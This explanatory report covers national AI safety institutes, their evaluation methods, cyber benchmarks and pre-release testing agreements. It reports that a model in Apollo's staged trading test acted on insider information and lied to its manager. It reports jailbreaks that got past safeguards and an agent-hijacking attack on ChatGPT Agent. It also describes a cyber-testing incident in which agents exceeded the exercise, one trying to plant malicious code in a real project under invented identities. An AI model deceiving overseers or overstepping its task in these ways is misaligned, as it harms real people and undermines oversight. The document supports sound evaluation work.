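# How Evaluation Results Inform the Work of National AI Safety Institutes

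## What national AI safety institutes are and what they test

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises officials on the results. It tests models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes before public release, and reports its findings to ministers, security agencies and the companies. In most countries the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so its findings have an effect only if others act on them.

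Companies also test their own models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two reasons for having a state body as well: companies' testing follows no common quality standard, and some tests involve national security, so only officials with the right authorisation can run them.

### Origins and names

The first institute grew out of a taskforce that the UK government set up in April 2023. Kore and Dhawan recount in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then obtained promises of early access to new models from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2023 Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the AI Safety Institute there. Countries and leading AI companies at the summit recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models together. By February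 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers, according to its published approach to evaluations (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

The United States announced its own institute in the same month as the summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Japan followed early in 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members run some tests jointly.

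The number of countries with an institute depends on what one counts. Shortly after the Seoul summit, *AI Safety Institutes* listed dedicated bodies in the US, the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore. France, Italy, Germany and Australia had joined the international effort without one. Kore and Dhawan describe a second wave that includes India, Germany, Brazil and Israel, with some of them still only announced in 2025. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the number of countries with a body like the UK's at ten. However, they cite the announcement that launched the network, and not every member of the network had an institute.

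The two oldest institutes have changed their names. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and the center tests the same commercial models as before.

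Kore and Dhawan report that the UK government took bias and freedom of speech out of its institute's remit when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The early programme had included effects on society, and one test looked for class bias in career advice. Researchers told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. When they added that the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian. The institute's current list of research areas includes "societal resilience" and the use of AI to influence people's views, but not bias.

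### Six bodies compared

The bodies in the table do similar technical work under quite different legal arrangements.

| Body | Parent and resources | Legal powers | Main risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Cabinet Office (until 2026 the science ministry, DSIT); £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | None over companies or models | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, weak safeguards, loss of human control |
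| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce; $10 million a year | None over companies; works by voluntary agreement | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws in foreign models |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Regulator: can request information and impose sanctions | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None as a regulator | Harmful output, misinformation, privacy, security |
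| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | None as a regulator | Misuse, loss of control, technical failure |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with public funding | None as a regulator | Model safety, reliability of AI-generated content |

The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Associated Press story also reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The fraction may be closer to a ninth, since the £66 million that the UK's AI Security Institute gives as its yearly funding is about $88 million at 2026 exchange rates. The gap is likely to grow, because in October 2026 HM Treasury's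 *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years.

AISI seems to have moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government, although AISI's own website still names DSIT. In July 2026 the UK government (2026) announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments, and the business magazine Raconteur reported that AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that in early August a senior member of parliament was still complaining that ministers had not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go. By 12 October, however, the Cabinet Office was publishing announcements jointly with AISI.

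AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take it for granted. In November 2024, AISI's leaders wrote that ministers intended to put the institute "onto a statutory footing". Two years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking for legislation. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, and to restrict or halt their deployment, among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

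The US center is in a similar position. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and says it will "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. Of the six, only the EU's AI Office is a regulator.

### The kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Institutes combine several kinds. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott, then AISI's director, and Leung, its chief technology officer, refers to "suites" of tests because no single test gives a full picture of a model's risks.

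The easiest kind of test to run is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A computer can usually run it without help, and researchers can quickly repeat it on each new model. AISI put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Such scores are limited evidence of practical skill, since answering questions about microbes is very different from handling them. AISI therefore used the scores mainly to decide where its experts should look more closely.

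In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this lets testers follow up on whatever they notice. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research, a firm that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, set up a language model as a stock trader for an imaginary company. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it with messages about looming bankruptcy, and then had a "colleague" pass on a confidential tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. AISI warned that a single staged example does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

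An uplift study measures how much AI help adds to what people could do without it. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same difficult task, let only one group use a model, and compare the results, much as in a medical trial. The comparison group is essential, but early work often lacked one. Before the Bletchley summit, AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber attack into small tasks and had experts score language models on each. They concluded that the models of the time might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. This conclusion rested on expert judgement because there was no comparison group of novices working without the models.

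A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers use to measure how much of a long attack an AI agent can complete. An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools with little supervision. In a simple test, the agent starts with one office worker's password and has to reach a payroll server several machines away, and the testers count the stages it completes. Long tasks like this reveal failures that short ones miss. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, once told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Scoring only the research and the email would have made the agent look much more dangerous than it was.

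Safeguard tests measure whether the refusals and filters a developer has added stop a model from giving harmful help. Working with the firm Faculty AI, AISI found that users could immediately get past the safeguards of the models tested with basic prompting, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In some cases the safeguards did not respond to a harmful request, so the testers needed no workaround. Safeguard tests and ability tests have to be read together. A model with dangerous knowledge and strong safeguards may be safe enough behind a company's own service, but if the company publishes the model's parameters, users can download them and remove the safeguards.

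### Research-grade and operational results

Institutes run these tests to gain knowledge and to support decisions. Researchers seeking a research-grade result can take the time to repeat the test, publish the method and let others find fault with it. An operational result has to support a decision by a certain date, such as the day a company plans to release a model, and the people who need it must use whatever is ready.

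The AI Security Institute's work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is mostly research. The institute compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models and found that two recent open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. These findings help people plan cyber defences because they suggest how soon an ability seen in a closed model will be available to everybody, and they would be nearly as useful a month later.

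The testing that ministers announced in October 2026 is operational. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was then evaluating the latest generation of models, while the government was preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents. Time lost in this kind of testing cannot be made up. A 17-day interruption would hardly matter to a study of long-term trends, but it could use up most of the time testers have with a new model before its public release.

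Institutes also have to choose what to test because of deadlines. AISI said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model. It selected models by their estimated risk, using signs such as how much computing power was used in training and how widely available the model would be. It evaluated 16 models in its first year.

The same test may serve both purposes. Benchmark scores that researchers collected to study progress may be the only evidence available when a minister asks about a new model, but a reader often cannot tell from a score how much time and effort went into producing it.

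### What the institutes say their results mean

AISI has been careful to limit what others may conclude from its work. Ilott and Leung write that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model as safe. They describe the purpose as giving governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". In an earlier statement that reads more like a legal disclaimer, the AI Safety Institute says that it gives companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy and takes no responsibility for their release decisions.

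This caution has good scientific grounds. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model may fail the test only because the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon. Certification would also require agreed standards, and AISI wrote in 2024 that the field had virtually none. Likewise, when a company releasing a model mentions that AISI tested it, that does not mean AISI found it safe.

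The word "intervene" is also a weakness in the statement. A UK minister who receives an alarming result has no legal power to halt a release, but can warn the public, strengthen defences or press the company to wait. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes this point, saying that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action where the public and company assessments of a model differ.

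### The path of a result

There are five steps between a worry about a model and a decision about it: test, access, estimate, check and use. Suppose officials want to know whether a new model would help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's computers. Researchers first design the test, perhaps by building a cyber range that resembles a hospital network. They then need access to the model, which in the UK and the US usually requires the developer's consent. That access may or may not include a version without safeguards.

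A test score such as "12 stages out of 20" is not enough to answer the officials' question, so someone has to use it to estimate what the model could do for a real attacker in a real hospital. Other people then check that estimate by looking for faulty tasks, for answers the model had already seen in training, and for signs that more computing time would have changed the outcome. Once the estimate has been checked, a health ministry might order hospitals to repair a weakness, the developer might delay the release or strengthen its filters, and a security agency might file the finding and do nothing.

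## How research methods become an institute's tests

An institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers rarely has to invent a test from nothing. Universities, security firms and AI companies publish many benchmarks, and the institute's own staff may have built a suitable test for an earlier model. It is harder to choose tasks relevant to the harm officials have in mind. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes a method for this. Researchers write down a specific path from an ability, such as a certain kind of programming, to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and then look for tasks that cover the abilities along that path. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area does not mean a model is weak in the others.

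The path also affects the details of a test. If officials are worried about novice attackers, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, researchers use a harmless stand-in task and have to show, with help from experts in the field, that success at it is good evidence of the dangerous ability.

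### Where the tasks come from

Public benchmarks take an institute the least work, because their makers have already written and tried out the tasks. Outsiders can also look for mistakes in them, and two institutes that use the same benchmark can compare results. AISI and CAISI have both adopted ExploitBench, a set of browser vulnerabilities from Carnegie Mellon University. They ran it in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), draws on a small set of public and private benchmarks.

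Institutes also write their own tasks. For scientific subjects, AISI has experts write open-ended questions, each with a rubric listing what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. A language model then marks the answers against the rubric, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. Cyber tasks are easier to mark. In a "capture the flag" challenge, researchers hide a short piece of text on a practice computer, and an agent solves the challenge by finding and returning it.

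For specialised work, an institute may bring in an outside firm, as AISI did with Trail of Bits and Faculty AI in its first year. More recently, AISI worked with the security company Irregular to study how much computing power AI agents need to show their full ability at cyber tasks. Working with outside firms gives an institute skills its staff may lack, but the institute must trust another organisation with sensitive material.

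In November 2024 AISI also tried a bounty, offering outsiders money for new tests of dangerous abilities and new agent scaffolds, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds results back to it and lets it try again. A bounty can reach people the institute would never have thought to hire, but the institute has to check what they submit, because a task that looks difficult may have an easy workaround.

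Grants work more slowly and mostly pay for research. In October 2024 AISI invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 to study the safety of AI in wider society, and it announced 20 recipients the following April. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million from AISI and its partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects on how to make AI systems behave as intended. This research may later provide methods for new tests, but an institute that has to assess a model next month needs tasks that already work.

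### Why some tasks stay secret

A test loses much of its value if a model was trained on the answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a published question and its solution. The model can then answer correctly from memory, and the score no longer shows whether it could solve a similar problem that nobody had written about. A developer could also deliberately train a model on published tasks to improve its score.

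NIST has started to withhold some data for this kind of testing. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

Institutes have a second reason for secrecy in the fields they care about most. A good set of questions about misusing biology, for example, shows readers which steps are difficult and important. UK AISI therefore restricts such material to staff who need it, and uses code names for each company and each testing exercise. Testing can also reveal the tasks, because a company that hosts a model can record every question sent to it. AISI has asked for guarantees that companies will not keep such records.

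Secrecy makes the results harder to check, because outsiders cannot find a badly worded question or a faulty marking rule in a test they have never seen. Institutes reduce this problem by running public and private tests side by side. If a model does well on the public tasks and much worse on private ones of similar difficulty, memorised answers are a likely explanation.

### Preparing for a deadline

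To meet short deadlines in 2024, AISI did most of the work before it had access to a model. Its staff wrote and reviewed the tasks, decided how to score and analyse the results, and drafted the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expected to make. This resembles preregistration in medicine, where researchers commit to a method before they see any data. Staff still had to adjust prompts and tools once they had access, because each model responds differently.

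If researchers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the score, the model will look more capable than it is. AISI therefore keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and for the final test.

AISI also ordered its methods by the time and effort they took. Automated tests came first, and took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They covered many subjects but gave low-confidence results. If they suggested a worrying increase in ability, staff spent another week or two on tailored prompts, new ways of attacking the safeguards and some expert red-teaming. The most serious cases called for several weeks of work by experts and sometimes an uplift study. AISI described this as an ideal it was still working towards. It did not know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would have caught, and after such a miss staff would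 not run the slower tests.

### ExploitBench

Many cyber benchmarks pass an agent if it can crash a faulty program. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, and that a pass-or-fail score does not show how far a model got. They selected 41 vulnerabilities reported since 2024 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They divided the work of exploiting a vulnerability into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers.

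In the lowest tier, the agent only has to make the faulty lines of code run. In the middle tiers, it must trigger the fault, gain limited control inside V8's protective barrier, and then extend that control beyond the barrier. In the top tier, it must run code of its own choosing on the target.

For each attempt, the agent gets an isolated computer with the vulnerable version of V8, its source code, a short description of the fault and the patch that fixed it. V8's normal defences are switched on. The agent has up to 300 turns, each consisting of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on money or time would penalise models that are expensive or run on slow servers. The agent can submit work for marking as often as it likes, and it keeps credit for every step it reaches.

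A program, not an AI model, marks the agent's work by running it against clean copies of V8 that the agent cannot alter. For the higher steps, the program sets the agent's code a challenge with random values, repeats the challenge three times under changed conditions, and gives credit only if the code succeeds every time. These checks are important because descriptions of the vulnerabilities are public and a model may have read them. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained fixed values that the agent had guessed or picked up earlier, and none earned credit. A model can still use general techniques that it learned in training, but human experts rely on such techniques too.

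Some design choices raise scores and others lower them. Each model tries each vulnerability three times, and the headline result counts every step reached in any attempt, so it is closer to a model's best performance than to its typical performance. But an attack that works only occasionally gets no credit, even though it might be enough for a patient attacker.

ExploitBench leaves out the start and the end of a real attack. The agent does not have to find the vulnerability, because it is given the patch. The benchmark therefore measures the danger to people who have not yet installed a fix that is already public. Lee and Brumley also exclude turning a demonstration into a usable weapon, hiding it from security software, and making it work on computers whose exact set-up is unknown. They warn against treating the scores as a rate of successful attacks. All 41 vulnerabilities are in one unusually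 well-defended piece of software, so the scores are a poor guide to attacks on a hospital network with old machines and weak passwords.

ExploitBench moved quickly from research into government use. The paper is dated 15 May 2026, and AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, one week after the model's release. Because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and therefore gave it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

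The institutes also combined the steps back into a single percentage for their main chart. Kimi K3 scored 32%, although it did not reach the top step on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The institutes published the count for each step too, which is a better starting point for an official who wants to know what the model could do.

### "The Last Ones"

ExploitBench tests one difficult skill in depth. An attack on an organisation usually requires many easier skills used in the right order, which a cyber range is better suited to measuring. One such range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four connected sections. Experts built it around a 32-step attack path, which UK AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

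The agent starts inside the network, as if someone had already got past the outer defences, and nobody helps it. The testers set a fixed limit on how much text the model can read and write, and record the furthest step it reaches. They repeated this ten times for Kimi K3 because an agent may get lost early on one attempt and go much further on another.

Recording the furthest step a model reaches gives more information than recording only pass or fail. UK AISI argued in 2024 that tests should give partial credit, so that officials can see a model approaching a dangerous level before it gets there. However, the steps are not equally difficult, so stopping at step 16 does not mean a model has done half the work. Because the steps form a chain, the score also does not show whether the model could have managed the later steps.

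The range is also easier to attack than a real network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would normally raise an alarm. The designers also made sure that there is a way through, which is not true of every real network. From Kimi K3's one complete run, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own when someone directs it and gives it initial access. In the hospital example, officials would still need to know how an intruder would get in and how quickly the hospital's staff would notice.

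Cyber ranges take a lot of expert work to build and can become too easy within months. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the range "The Last Ones". Once the strongest models can regularly finish a range, the institute can no longer use it to tell which of them is more capable and needs a harder one. A well-defended version would be the obvious next step because it would also remove the biggest difference from a real network.

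### Inspect and Inspect Evals

Much of the work in testing a model is sending it each task, running the tools it calls, recording what happens and marking the result. If every research group writes its own software for this, two groups can get different scores from the same questions without knowing why. AISI built a common framework called Inspect for its own tests and made it open source in April 2024, so anyone can use or change it for free.

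An evaluation in Inspect is defined as a *task*, which combines a *dataset*, a *solver* and a *scorer*. The dataset is a list of problems with their correct answers or marking instructions. The solver controls how the model works on each problem. A simple solver sends the question and collects the reply, while a more elaborate one lets the model run commands on an isolated computer, look at the results and continue until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The scorer compares the final answer with the correct one, either by matching text or by having another model apply a rubric.

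In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the dataset describes the practice computer and holds the hidden text. The solver gives the model a command line, and the scorer checks whether the model submitted that text. Because the parts are separate, researchers can replace one without changing the others. They can run the same problems on a new model by changing the model name. They can also keep the model and improve the solver to see how much of a low score was due to poor tools.

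Inspect Evals is a shared library of tests written for the Inspect framework. AISI launched it in November 2024 with dozens of evaluations. Another institute can download a test, choose a model and run the same problems with the same solver and scorer. If its result differs from the published one, its researchers can compare the transcripts problem by problem to see where the runs diverged.

Shared code does not guarantee the same result. Models give somewhat different answers each time, developers update them without changing the name, and a model used as a judge may no longer be available a year later. The practice computer can also change if it downloads newer software whenever someone rebuilds it. Lee and Brumley, who wrote their own software for running ExploitBench, addressed this by locking the version of every component they could identify, and they published the code and the complete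 test environments. A full run is still expensive. The strongest model in their study cost an average of $204 per attempt, or about $25,000 for three attempts at all 41 vulnerabilities.

Institutes have begun to agree on how to do this work as well as on which software to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated tests from planning to checking the code for errors. This check deserves its own stage because a broken tool and an incapable model can both produce a score of zero.

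### Uplift studies

Unlike these automated tests, uplift studies involve people trying to do something with a model's help. AISI has wanted to use these studies to interpret its cheaper tests. If a trial showed that a model with a certain benchmark score gave people a dangerous amount of help, staff could watch for that score in later models without repeating the trial.

The useful comparison in a trial is usually between AI plus the internet and the internet alone, because most people who lack an AI model still have a search engine. Researchers also have to decide how much time to give participants, how to keep them motivated and how much they should know at the start. UK AISI adds that the tasks must be informative about misuse without being harmful themselves.

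Active Site, a research organisation that studies AI and biology, ran one of the largest trials of this kind in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet only. The participants attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, including growing cells, that together stood in for the work of constructing a virus. The main outcome was how many participants completed the core set of tasks.

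Hardly anyone did, only four people (5.2%) in the group with AI and five (6.6%) in the group without it. That difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with a slight disadvantage or with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

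So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect on the main outcome. By a standard calculation, a study with about 76 people in each group and a base rate near 7% has a good chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raises that rate to roughly 22%. The result is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all.

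The age of the models matters more to officials in late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since the trial and people have had more practice using them. A trial that finds little effect can show that a certain level of benchmark performance was not enough to make a large difference, but not what level would be. The models in the trial already did well on written biology tests, so later models' high scores are not proof of practical uplift. Researchers could most safely use the result as a baseline, repeating the same tasks with a newer model to see whether the gap between the groups has grown.

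Repeating a trial in this way requires agreement on how to run one. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) borrow a framework of four questions about an experiment from the social sciences and add a principle on openness and repeatability. The questions are whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would explain, whether the AI caused it, whether the tasks measure the ability that matters, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. An uplift study can easily fail on the second question, because participants in the comparison group may use a chatbot on their phones and make the AI look less useful than it was. The third and fourth are harder for an institute to settle, because it cannot recruit real attackers or have them carry out a real attack.

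NIST is now working on official guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents an earlier draft, which covered only tests that a computer can run and mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence) announces a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, which CAISSI published on 24 November 2026. This draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so researchers who have run such studies can still influence the final version.

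## Access to models before release and what developers do with the findings

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access. In the UK and the US, developers do this under voluntary agreements. How much the testers can find, and whether there is still time to fix any problems, depends largely on how early developers give access and what else they provide.

### The agreements

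The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two sides intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to major new models from both companies before and after their public release. In return, it planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its UK counterpart.

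The arrangement continued after the change of government in Washington. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

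According to the announcement text in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also wrote that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. It did not list the evaluations, and the total seems to include tests of models that were already public.

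Microsoft signed with AISI at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes both agreements largely as joint research. The company will work with CAISI to develop datasets and methods for adversarial testing, and with AISI to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft promises to have its most advanced models tested, but does not say how long before a release the institutes will get them.

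### What the testers receive

The simplest form of access is the interface that customers use, where testers send a request and read the reply. This is a poor way to measure dangerous abilities because, when the model refuses to answer, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard has worked.

In 2024, UK AISI asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version intended for the public. It wanted to be able to switch individual safeguards on and off and to train the model further on tasks it chose. It also asked for regular discussions with the developer's staff, who know best how to get good results from the model, and for the developer's test results to compare with its own.

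AISI probably did not get all of this at first. It tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and a forum post from that month, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that AISI's access was as shallow as possible. This claim is based on what Anthropic left out of its documentation, which is weak evidence. But the concern is reasonable, because testers with shallow access may miss an ability that users later discover, since users have far more time and can draw on newer techniques.

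A year later AISI had much deeper access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave AISI for a test of its safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy documents. AISI could also read the written reasoning of the AI models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which helped it see why an attack had succeeded or failed.

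Anthropic provided models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one layer of defence after another. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers also saw the scores its filters gave each message, so they could tell at once whether a change had brought them closer to getting through. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

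Testers with this much help are more capable than any ordinary attacker. OpenAI had also switched off the system that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour. An attack that works under these conditions reveals a real weakness, but criminals may be unable to find it.

Deep access can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported an incident in its cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5, run with the developer's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. One agent in the wider set of tests tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports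 that the maintainer rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring around such tests. These precautions make sense, but they make the tests less realistic and give testers fewer chances to run them.

### The joint tests of 2024

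The first detailed public results of pre-release testing came from two joint exercises by the UK and US institutes in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model released on 22 October, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers one released on 5 December. Both models are now obsolete, but the reports show what testers can do in a short period of access.

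The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with similar ones that were already public. The table gives each main score beside the best result among the comparison models. The o1 figures for the UK cyber test are from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
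| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are small. On the US cyber test, for example, Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The clearest sign of a new ability was in the cyber results, where o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had completed.

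The biology results depended heavily on the tools testers provided. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions, but sometimes did better than the experts when the US institute gave it software for analysing biological data. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The US institute tried public jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, and they worked in most cases. The UK institute used both public and private jailbreaks and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. NIST cautioned that these results alone could not determine how risky the model was, because a company may have other protections against misuse.

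Staff can spend much of a short testing period fixing technical problems, as they did with o1. The early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks, read the transcripts and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran the full set, found that some faults remained, went back to the practice tasks to reduce them and ran everything again.

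Each model had ten attempts at every US cyber challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1's success rate per attempt was 35%. Cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and commented on how realistic and difficult the tasks were.

US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find better ways of working with o1 once it was public, and they had spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. The scores may therefore understate what the model could do.

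The two accounts of o1 differ on one figure, its score on the UK's apprentice-level cyber tasks. NIST's summary gives 36%, which would put o1 ten points behind the best comparison model. The technical report gives 46%, level with that model. An official who read only the summary would have thought o1 weaker at this kind of task than a model already available to the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both saw findings before release, but the institutes published the Claude results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after. If the institutes had found something alarming, only the company and the two governments could have acted on it before the model was released.

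UK AISI suggested in October 2024 that evaluators could gain time by doing most of their testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, leaving only a check of the finished version for the last days before release. It had not worked out how similar the two models would have to be. Late training can change how a model behaves, so an institute that relied on a proxy would still need to repeat at least its most important tests on the final model.

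### Fixes and retests

The joint tests compared models with one another. In 2025 the institutes worked more like security testers, looking for specific weaknesses the companies could fix.

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws and at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

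CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI. Either way, a shorter test might well have ended with a report that the flaws were harmless.

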